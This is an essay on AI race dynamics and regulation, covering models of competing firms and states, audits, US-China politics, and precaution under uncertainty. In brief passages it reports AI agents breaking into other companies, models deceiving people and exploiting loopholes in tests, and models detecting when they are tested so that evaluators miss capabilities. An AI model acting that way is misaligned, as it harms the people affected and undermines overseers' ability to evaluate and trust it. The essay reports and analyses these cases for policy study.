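Faster news that a rival has stopped can also make agreement harder. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the two can stop together when that news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. When it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because the wait for proof is short enough to tempt both firms, and if both wait, neither stops. When it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and a rational rival soon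 follows. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even where a large one would help.

### Pausing and starting again

Real companies can pause development and later resume it, and the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. It also assumes that, at any time, safety research is sufficient for AI only up to a certain level of capability. This safe level rises steadily, but more slowly than firms can develop AI at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the safe level, so two firms run no risk if they develop AI slowly enough to stay at or below it.

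Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm working at full speed raises its own profit by 30% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%. The safe level rises at half of full speed, and the hazard rate is constant whenever a firm is above it. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep to the safe level, their profits grow by 5%. The outcome then depends on the hazard rate:

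- Below 5% a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more to the firms than the risk, so they do not keep to the safe level.
- Between 5% and 15%, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so this is an assurance game.
- Above 15%, a firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

The upper figure is 15% because a firm that halves its speed gives up half of the 30% growth that its own work brings.

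Firms that see each other's progress immediately can therefore sustain restraint whenever both would earn more from it than from racing. The problem arises when the hazard is low enough that the profits from racing outweigh the danger to the firms themselves. A 4% yearly chance of catastrophe would alarm most people, but these firms would both prefer racing to mutual restraint, so they would have no reason to want an agreement. Only someone who counted the harm to outsiders would ask for one.

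Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the safe level rose at three-quarters of full speed, the two limits would fall to 2.5% and 7.5%, because firms would give up less growth by staying within it. Restraint is harder when firms can race secretly. AI companies often have more capable models than the ones they sell, so a firm may not discover that a rival has broken its promise until the rival releases a new model. In the example where the safe level rises at half speed, if firms discount the future by 15% a year and the hazard is 6%, restraint lasts only if rivals discover secret progress within a year. If the hazard is 10%, restraint can survive a delay of almost six years, because the race that would follow discovery is a worse punishment.

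### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs during the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. When the labs race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, and the period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, and the period would last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The labs could still reach the end of the period with so small a share because their computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months.

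These figures are scenario assumptions and their consequences, not predictions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50% research share, then sets the importance of a head start so that racing labs settle on that share.

To explain the gap between 18 months and 69, he asks how much a further month of delay would have to lower the total hazard before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule the answer is 0.25 percentage points, the rate at which labs discount the future each month. For a racing lab it is

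N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.3%.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The number κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the value of the prize as a share of everything at stake for the labs. The discount rate is multiplied by three because of an externality, since each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own research creates. The much larger second term reflects the contest for the prize. With this κ, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

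The table shows what happens if only one of these forces is at work. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete for the prize but count all the hazard they create | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed wins no prize, but labs count only a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
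| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if labs already count all the hazard they create, removing the contest only lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the common rule's reduction. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the contest and the hazard that labs ignore multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

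In Gan's model, the risk also rises with the number of labs. Two racing labs would take 28 months with a 53% risk, and four would take under 15 months with an 81% risk. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although in Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing power. He also assumes at first that each extra lab reduces the hazard every other lab creates at a given speed. Without that assumption, labs can slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases he calculates.

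### One lab's restraint, audits and open publication

In Gan's scenario, if one of the three labs cut its capability research to 0.06%, the others would slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan's model also shows that a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up if the prize is small compared with what every lab keeps whether it wins or not. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. They told the University of Chicago that competitors should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. Both models give some reason to think that one lab's restraint helps, but that lab may lose the market, and in Gan's scenario the gain in safety would be modest.

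A binding rule could help while slowing development far less than the 69-month figure suggests. The best rule that delayed the end of the period by no more than a year would still lower the risk from 75% to 47%.

Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the Accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits might make labs spend more on safety, so he raises the safety share of every lab's computing power from 5% to 25%. In the model, the labs respond to the lower danger by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

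That is still a large benefit from safety work. Gan does not test how well the audits would work, and his conclusion applies only to auditors who cannot delay a release. If an auditor could hold back a model until it passed, the audit would also limit speed.

Open publication would slow the labs as much as the common rule if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities. No lab could then get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would advance them all equally, so the lab would weigh the whole hazard against the whole benefit. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and any delay gives the publisher a head start. The result is useful mainly for showing how much of the race depends on keeping discoveries private.

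### How far the numbers can be trusted

The split between the prize and the externality depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%, so the externality becomes the larger cause. Below about 12%, discounting and the externality would push the labs beyond the research share he assumes, even without a contest. He notes that AI researchers in surveys typically put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those answers do not assume development at full speed, so the comparable figure should be higher, but nobody knows by how much. The claim that the prize drives the race is therefore strongest for people who think the danger is very high.

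The labs in Gan's model also care only about what they have at the end. They earn nothing from customers along the way, whereas a real company that moved computing power from research to customers would earn some income. This omission probably makes racing look more attractive than it is. The common rule serves the labs' joint profits and leaves out everyone else, so 69 months is not the best length for society.

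None of these models uses data on how companies behave, and it takes experiments to find out whether people take more risk when they fear falling behind. The models do explain how a race can continue even when nobody is reckless and everyone sees the danger. They also suggest that labs should have to pay for more of the harm they might cause if the externality matters most, and that a smaller prize would help if the contest matters most.

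A "windfall clause" is a promise by companies to share any extreme profits from AI. According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, such a promise could in theory make the race completely safe and leave every firm better off, as long as the firms agree to it before one of them has a clear lead. A company that expects to win has less reason to sign. The firms gain most when the race is most dangerous, because the promise protects each of them if it loses.

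A common rule or a windfall clause works only if it covers every serious competitor. Gan leaves foreign labs out of his model, and he points out that they could use any findings American labs published. A strong lab outside American law could keep racing for the prize, and the labs that obeyed the rule would again fear losing it.

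## The view that slowing down would let another country win

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that a lead in AI brings military and economic power, and that China will keep developing the technology whatever the United States does. If so, any limit on American developers would help their Chinese rivals.

President Donald Trump made this argument in September 2026 when he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, and that he dismissed the developers' warnings as "a hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI labs should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important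 to stay ahead of China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters reports for Johnson's and Bessent's statements.

Trump sees little danger in AI, so he sees little reason to slow its development. Bessent's position allows some rules, as long as they do not make the United States lose its lead.

The argument is strongest if a lead in AI is decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some writers think the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. If these people are right, a country that fell behind at the wrong moment might never get a chance to catch up. A lead could also be useful without being decisive, for example by giving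 a country better intelligence or stronger defences against hackers. But someone who expects only benefits like these should accept much less risk to keep the lead.

Amodei wants a slowdown but accepts much of this argument. When an interviewer asked him whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he called this "the toughest dilemma", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He would like countries to agree on a speed limit for AI one day, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons. But he doubts this is possible, because the military advantage from pulling ahead is so large.

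Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. In January he criticised the sale of advanced AI chips to China, partly because the sales leave developers less time to understand the technology, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). He thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026)). A country with a twelve-month lead could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, provided its rival did not speed up. The national-security argument therefore need only rule out restraint that lasts longer than the lead.

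### How Chinese commentators and officials see the debate

Several Chinese commentators think Amodei and his opponents in Washington want the same thing. Qi, a writer for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies are calling for a slowdown because Chinese models are catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma said. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, who works at a Chinese trade research academy, said Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat those countries.

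Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. That is too strong, since OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer. But his suspicion is easier to understand given that Amodei asked not only for a slowdown but also for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese labs that allegedly train their models on the output of American ones. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that the plan would preserve the American lead. A state newspaper chose to print these comments, but they do not show what the Chinese government would accept.

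Chinese officials have been less specific. On 14 September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to talk of a slowdown by calling for the "open and inclusive development of AI". He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper efforts to govern the technology. In the remarks Qi reports, he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown binding both countries.

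Earlier official Chinese statements mix rivalry with concern about safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an April 2025 speech in which President Xi Jinping urged officials to master advanced chips and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country", evidently the United States, of seeking technological hegemony. That year Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister, told an AI safety summit in Britain that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.

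China regulates AI. In its 2023 rules for generative AI, it dropped a proposal to license every service in advance but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Rendall and his co-authors think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could create the competitor that Washington fears. But the Chinese government debates these questions in private, and Abiri admits that outsiders have to infer its intentions from speeches and rule changes, so it is hard to be confident about whether China would slow down.

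### Why states are harder to restrain than firms

If OpenAI and Anthropic cannot trust each other to slow down, Congress can pass a law that binds them both. But no government has authority over both the United States and China, so an agreement between them works only if each side prefers to keep it.

The stakes also differ, because a company that loses a race loses money and its owners can invest elsewhere, while a state that loses may fear for its independence. That fear can create a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe and arm in response. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds national prestige as a possible motive, citing research on the American-Soviet space race.

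Rivalry between states can also end in war. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate after an attack. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these detection methods. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis.

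States also often know less about each other than firms do. A company has to release a product to make money from it, which gives its rivals something to test, while an army can keep a system secret for years. Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missile silos in satellite images. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

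### When it is dangerous to be behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete for a lasting strategic advantage. Both learn more about a dangerous technology over time. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both states. Again, e measures enmity, and it is below 1 because both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

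A simplified example with invented numbers shows who is tempted to deploy too soon. Suppose early deployment carries a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of losing.

- A state that would certainly lose if it waited compares −0.2 − 0.5e with −e, so it gambles if its enmity is above 0.4.
- If the same state had weaker technology and only a 10% chance of winning, it would gamble only if its enmity were above 0.67.
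- A state that is level with its rival, and has an even chance of winning safely if it waits, would never gamble. It would still lose half the time and would add a 20% risk of disaster.

The full model gives a similar result. When enmity is high, a capable state that is behind cuts corners, so the danger falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the state behind is weak, that state waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. Stafford and his co-authors compare the states to runners. Runners who are far behind give up, and those who are level have little reason to cheat, but one who is slightly behind may see a short cut as the only way to win.

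A bigger American lead would not necessarily make the race safer. If China is capable and regards an American victory as almost as bad as a catastrophe, keeping it slightly behind could be the most dangerous policy. If China minds losing less, or is too far behind to win by taking risks, the lead would make both countries safer. The model does not show which case applies, because nobody has measured the enmity between the two governments.

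Safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one of the model's examples, where enmity is 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version before mastering the technology if doing so carries a risk above about 20%. Both always deploy it if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would start using something they had been avoiding. Larger improvements eventually make everyone safer.

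In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a bargain that could work without an enforcer. The leading state shares some of its technical discoveries, and in return the lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Each side keeps the bargain because it would lose something by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, though, the bargain works only for certain sizes of the gap between the two states.

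### How much a small lead is worth

In *Racing to the precipice*, whoever has the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before, but better performance now only raises its chance of winning. If the two states perform at k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

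e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead improves the odds of winning.

Consider two states that know they are equally capable. If one lowers its safety level by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by m/4 points. Winning instead of losing is worth its enmity multiplied by the safety level s, since neither outcome has any value if there is a disaster. The cost is that a disaster becomes one point more likely in the half of cases where that state wins. The gain and the cost balance when

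(m/4) × enmity × s = 1/2, which means s = 2/(m × enmity).

The table gives the results when enmity is 0.9.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster if the states are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

When the outcome depends heavily on luck, neither state cuts corners, because doing so would gain it little. When a small lead nearly guarantees victory, both states give up most of their precautions. Enmity matters just as much. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.9, two evenly matched states would take every precaution even with a decisiveness of 6.

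The models predict that two governments will take the greatest risks when both believe that a small lead in AI will decide everything, which is a problem for people who make that claim. The governments would race more cautiously if they believed that a lead was useful but temporary.

Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy raises or lowers the risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, states that know only their own capabilities run a greater risk than states that also know each other's if decisiveness is below about 6, and a smaller risk if it is above. Better intelligence about China's progress could therefore help or harm, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

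Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had discovered that the Soviet Union had four. The American arsenal still grew to more than a thousand by 1965. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme well enough to avoid provoking its rivals into a race. The paper has only four main cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private knowledge, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

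The basic version of the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but both countries may test dangerous systems during the race. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state gets less protection from its own care and so takes fewer precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of anyone's capability, the formula gives a safety level 45% lower than in the basic version, unless the states were already taking every precaution. This lends some support to American officials who doubt that caution at home is worthwhile while China races, although the same reasoning would make Chinese officials careless too.

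### Whether racing makes a country safer

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts that AI affects national security but rejects the conclusion that governments should remove safety rules. He argues that this conclusion follows only if three claims are all true:

- a short burst of speed produces a lead that lasts
- safety rules slow developers enough to matter in the race
- reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

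Abiri thinks that a lead in AI disappears within months and that well-designed rules barely slow development. Both are empirical claims. The claim about security is harder to settle because it compares different kinds of danger. Abiri examines it first for near-term disinformation and cyberattacks, then for biological weapons, and finally for AGI.

Abiri is most concrete about disinformation. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri favours labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. He argues that a country without such rules is an easier target. But these rules mostly apply to online platforms, and a government could adopt them without delaying any frontier model. His argument about disinformation is therefore good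 evidence against removing every rule, but it has little bearing on whether to slow development.

Biological weapons are a better test of this view. Abiri cites a report by the research institute RAND that found language models can lower the knowledge barriers to making known biological agents. A developer cannot take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download, and a lead over China offers no protection from a terrorist who uses that model. Screening DNA orders and testing models before release could reduce this danger. But American tests apply only to American models, so if a Chinese developer released an equally capable model without testing it, the terrorist could use that one.

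The Trump administration has itself acted as though releasing a model can do more harm than delaying it. In June 2026 it used export controls against two Anthropic models because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to Garekar. The country had no AI safety law that it could have used instead. The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that every domestic limit on AI helps China, though it was too short to show what a long slowdown would do.

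Abiri mainly argues that AGI is of no use to the country that builds it if nobody can control it. He cites tests in which AI models deceived people or exploited loopholes in their instructions, and warns that a military system with the same faults might start or escalate a conflict. The tests are real evidence of a problem, but the military catastrophe he warns of is a prediction.

Supporters of the race answer that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, they would rather it were a democracy, which could then set rules for everyone else from a position of strength. Abiri traces this answer to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side need not fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. The answer assumes that the winner will still be careful, but in the models, the state that wins a close race is often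 one that gave up its precautions to get ahead.

The disagreement is about how bad it would be to lose to China and whether China's choices depend on America's. The figures below are invented to show how these two questions combine.

| American choice | Chinese choice | United States wins | China wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps safety rules | Keeps safety rules | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Drops them | Keeps them | 65% | 20% | 15% |
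| Keeps them | Drops them | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Drops them | Drops them | 45% | 35% | 20% |

Suppose China will drop its rules whatever the United States does. Dropping the American rules then lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of disaster by five. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If China would instead keep its rules as long as the United States did, dropping the American rules lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by only five points and raises the chance of disaster by 15, so it makes sense only if a Chinese victory would be more than three times as bad as a disaster.

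The case for racing would be stronger if disaster were less likely. If every chance of disaster in the table were a tenth as large, with the difference added to the chance of an American victory, dropping the rules could be the better choice even if China did the same. A Chinese victory would only have to be more than 30% as bad as a disaster. An official who agrees with Abiri about how states behave can therefore still want to race because she thinks a disaster is unlikely.

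## The view that the harms are too uncertain to act on

Many people who oppose limits on AI accept that it could do harm, but they think nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. They would regulate only after people have used the technology and problems have appeared.

An early rule can discourage useful work. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) cites research finding that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

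An early rule can also miss its target, because AI changes quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers increasingly improve their models with techniques they apply after the initial training. If a 2023 law had limited only the computing power used for initial training, it would not have covered much of this progress.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. But the paper dates from June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. A good outcome is also weak evidence that a precaution was unnecessary, just as getting home safely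 without a seat belt is weak evidence that seat belts are useless.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting may make rules much harder to impose. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can control it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it, and control has become slow and expensive.

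According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the harms are hard to see early on because new technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only as people build them into products and use them widely. But wide use also makes a technology hard to remove. For example, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) suggests that once secondary schools rely on language models, it may be impossible to take them away, even if it becomes clear that students learn less.

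Developers can also become locked into one kind of AI. Gans compares AI with nuclear power, where early choices of reactor design followed military needs rather than safety or efficiency. If the dominant kind of AI turns out to be harmful, a safer kind may be too far behind to replace it. He therefore wants governments to fund research into several designs, including ones that few companies use.

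Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. By this standard, waiting for evidence about AI is reasonable only if governments will still be able to act on what they find.

### What it is worth to be able to change course

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". A refundable train ticket, for example, costs more than an ordinary one because the traveller can still change her mind.

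In a hypothetical example, a regulator must decide whether to allow a new AI system, and only the next two years count. There is a 65% chance that the system is safe and brings a net benefit of 10 a year, and a 35% chance that it is harmful and brings a net loss of 20 a year. If everyone uses it for a year, the regulator finds out whether it is safe or harmful.

In the first year, the system is worth 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 20 = −0.5 on average. In the second year, the regulator withdraws the system if it is harmful and keeps it if it is safe, so that year is worth 0.65 × 10 = 6.5. The total is 6, while a ban is worth nothing. The regulator should therefore allow the system despite an expected small loss in the first year, because she learns from that year whether to keep it.

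Now suppose nobody can withdraw the system once people have started using it. The second year is then also worth −0.5, so the total is −1 and a ban is better. Being able to withdraw the system was worth 7, because it gave a 35% chance of avoiding a loss of 20.

The table adds two more cautious policies. Under the first, the regulator lets half of the possible users have the system in the first year, which halves the benefits and losses and gives her a 50% chance of noticing any harm. Under the second, she holds the system back for a year of testing, which also has a 50% chance of finding any harm. Under both, she allows the system everywhere in the second year unless she has found harm.

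| Policy in the first year | Value if she can withdraw the system | Value if she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it for both years | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it everywhere | 6 | −1 |
| Allow it for half of users | 2.75 | 1 |
| Hold it back and test it | 3 | 3 |

If a regulator can withdraw an AI system after release, her best option is to allow it everywhere at once. Tests would have to find harm at least 93% of the time to be worth the delay. If she cannot withdraw it, testing first is best, and if no useful tests exist, allowing it for half of users is better than either a ban or a full release.

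A government that delays regulation because the harms are uncertain needs a way to notice harm and the power to withdraw a system. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

### Whether time or use reveals the harm

The example also depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn as time passes, even if nobody uses AI, and find that adopting the technology very slowly can be best.

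In their model, every industry chooses between an old technology and AI, which improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that AI will lead to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Industries that used AI would then suffer yearly damage worth between one and five times what they produce with it, and half of them would be unable to switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

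An industry should adopt AI once

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L.

If AI has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster at some point, a 5% chance each year that such a disaster arrives, and a 50% chance that an industry using it cannot switch back, the three probabilities multiply to 0.5%. Adopting AI is then worthwhile only if its yearly gain is more than 0.5% of the total future loss to an industry that is stuck with it. After 40 years without a disaster, one is less likely to be coming, and the threshold falls to about 0.08%. Industries where AI could do little damage have less to lose, so they adopt it first.

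In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, if AI raises output growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, every industry should be using it after about 40 years. If AI raises growth to 3.8%, the wait is almost 60 years, because a more capable AI also does more damage in a disaster. The model discounts the future by 4% a year, so the present value of a permanent harm that grows by 2.6% a year is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 times the harm in the first year. If the harm grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times the first-year harm. Faster growth lengthens the wait only where the damage would be larger than what the industry produces with AI. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt AI sooner.

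The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a realistic timetable. In the example, AI starts out no better than the old technology, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. With the slower growth rate, the rule keeps AI out of every industry for about 18 years. In reality, many companies already find AI better than what they used before, so they would lose something immediately from a delay. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the numbers that matter are hugely uncertain.

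Gans argues that time alone does not reveal the harm. In his model, which the two-year example follows, people learn about AI's dangers only by using it. He argues that laboratory tests can find a system's direct effects but not how people will adapt to it. For example, a test might show that AI makes it harder to assess students and could discourage them from working, but it would miss the benefits of personal tuition that appear over several years. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour for the worse once millions use it.

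Gans finds that the chance to learn is a reason to adopt AI faster if learning requires use and mistakes are reversible. In the two-year example, the regulator should allow the system if the chance of harm is below 50%. If she could learn nothing from the first year, the limit would be 33%.

But when adoption is permanent, Gans also often favours a gradual start. If the chance of harm in the example were 30%, a permanent release to everyone would be worth 2, but a release to half of users would be worth 3. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman less than their conclusions suggest. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of a pause.

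Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he compares with the harms of earlier information technology. His argument is much weaker for an irreversible catastrophe, because people would learn about the danger from the catastrophe itself. It could still apply if smaller accidents revealed the danger first, but nobody can be sure they would.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

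In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm learns about its technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Expanding is risky because the firm cannot reverse it, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears only part of the harm or gets an unusually large share of the gains.

One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much a firm can expand its technology in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. For example, a regulator might allow a medical AI system in 5% of hospitals in the first year and plan to allow it in 20% in the second. If the first hospitals reported serious errors, she would keep the cap at 5%. If the results were unusually good, she might raise it to 40%. A fixed deadline or a fixed ceiling on risk would not adjust to the evidence in this way.

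The regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately or how reckless it is. She therefore looks for the rule that leaves society best off in the worst case, when the firm's knowledge and motives are as unhelpful as possible. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that she should cap expansion at the pace she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information.

No rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by controlling the technology herself, because the firm might know nothing that she does not.

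The speed limit guarantees a result at least as good as the regulator would have achieved. If the firm expands as fast as the limit allows, it does what the regulator would have done. If it expands more slowly, it has seen bad news or wants to be able to stop if bad news arrives. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society, society would also want to avoid any danger that makes the firm hold back.

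Some other rules offer the same guarantee, including some that pay the firm to expand up to the limit. But the regulator would later want to cancel these payments, because they tempt the firm to ignore bad news that only it has seen. The speed limit involves no such payments, and the cap in each period is the one she would choose then anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only rule that both offers the guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may not take it seriously.

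The model assumes that the regulator can observe how far the firm has expanded its technology and can stop the firm at the limit. A regulator can count hospitals fairly easily, but measuring how capable an AI model is is much harder, especially if the lab has not released it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now detect more often when someone is testing them, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A regulator could limit computing power or the number of users instead, but neither is a reliable measure of danger.

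The model also has only one firm. If the firm had foreign competitors, the regulator might want to raise the limit for reasons unrelated to safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the limit should be or who should set it.

Two related papers reach similar conclusions. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo consider only learning through use and recommend a fixed tax on risky research and a strict quota on experiments. They compare this with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox, then use the experiment's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that a tax on expected harm would not be enough, because developers and regulators disagree about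 the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers believe.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Many environmental laws and treaties deal with uncertainty differently, by applying the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stricter versions require the developers of a new technology to prove it harmless before anyone may use it.

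Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to human extinction from AI. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is, but argue that the harm would be so large that states already have a duty under international law, including the right to life, to reduce the risk. They also acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires. Even if the duty exists, a government could claim to meet it with modest safety tests, so the principle does not settle how much restraint is necessary.

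The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strict version of the precautionary principle would forbid every course of action, because precautions have risks too. A ban on medical AI, for instance, might prevent some deaths from faulty diagnoses but cause others by delaying better treatments. If governments must avoid any action that might do serious harm, they can neither allow medical AI nor ban it.

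The strict version also leaves out how likely the harm is. In the two-year example, a permanent release brings a total benefit of 20 if the system is safe and a total loss of 40 if it is harmful. If the chance of harm were only 1%, releasing it would be worth 19.4 on average, but a regulator who insisted on proof of safety would still refuse.

Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, as long as the precaution does not require giving up too much. Extinction from AI seems to fit this description, since expert estimates of its probability vary widely.

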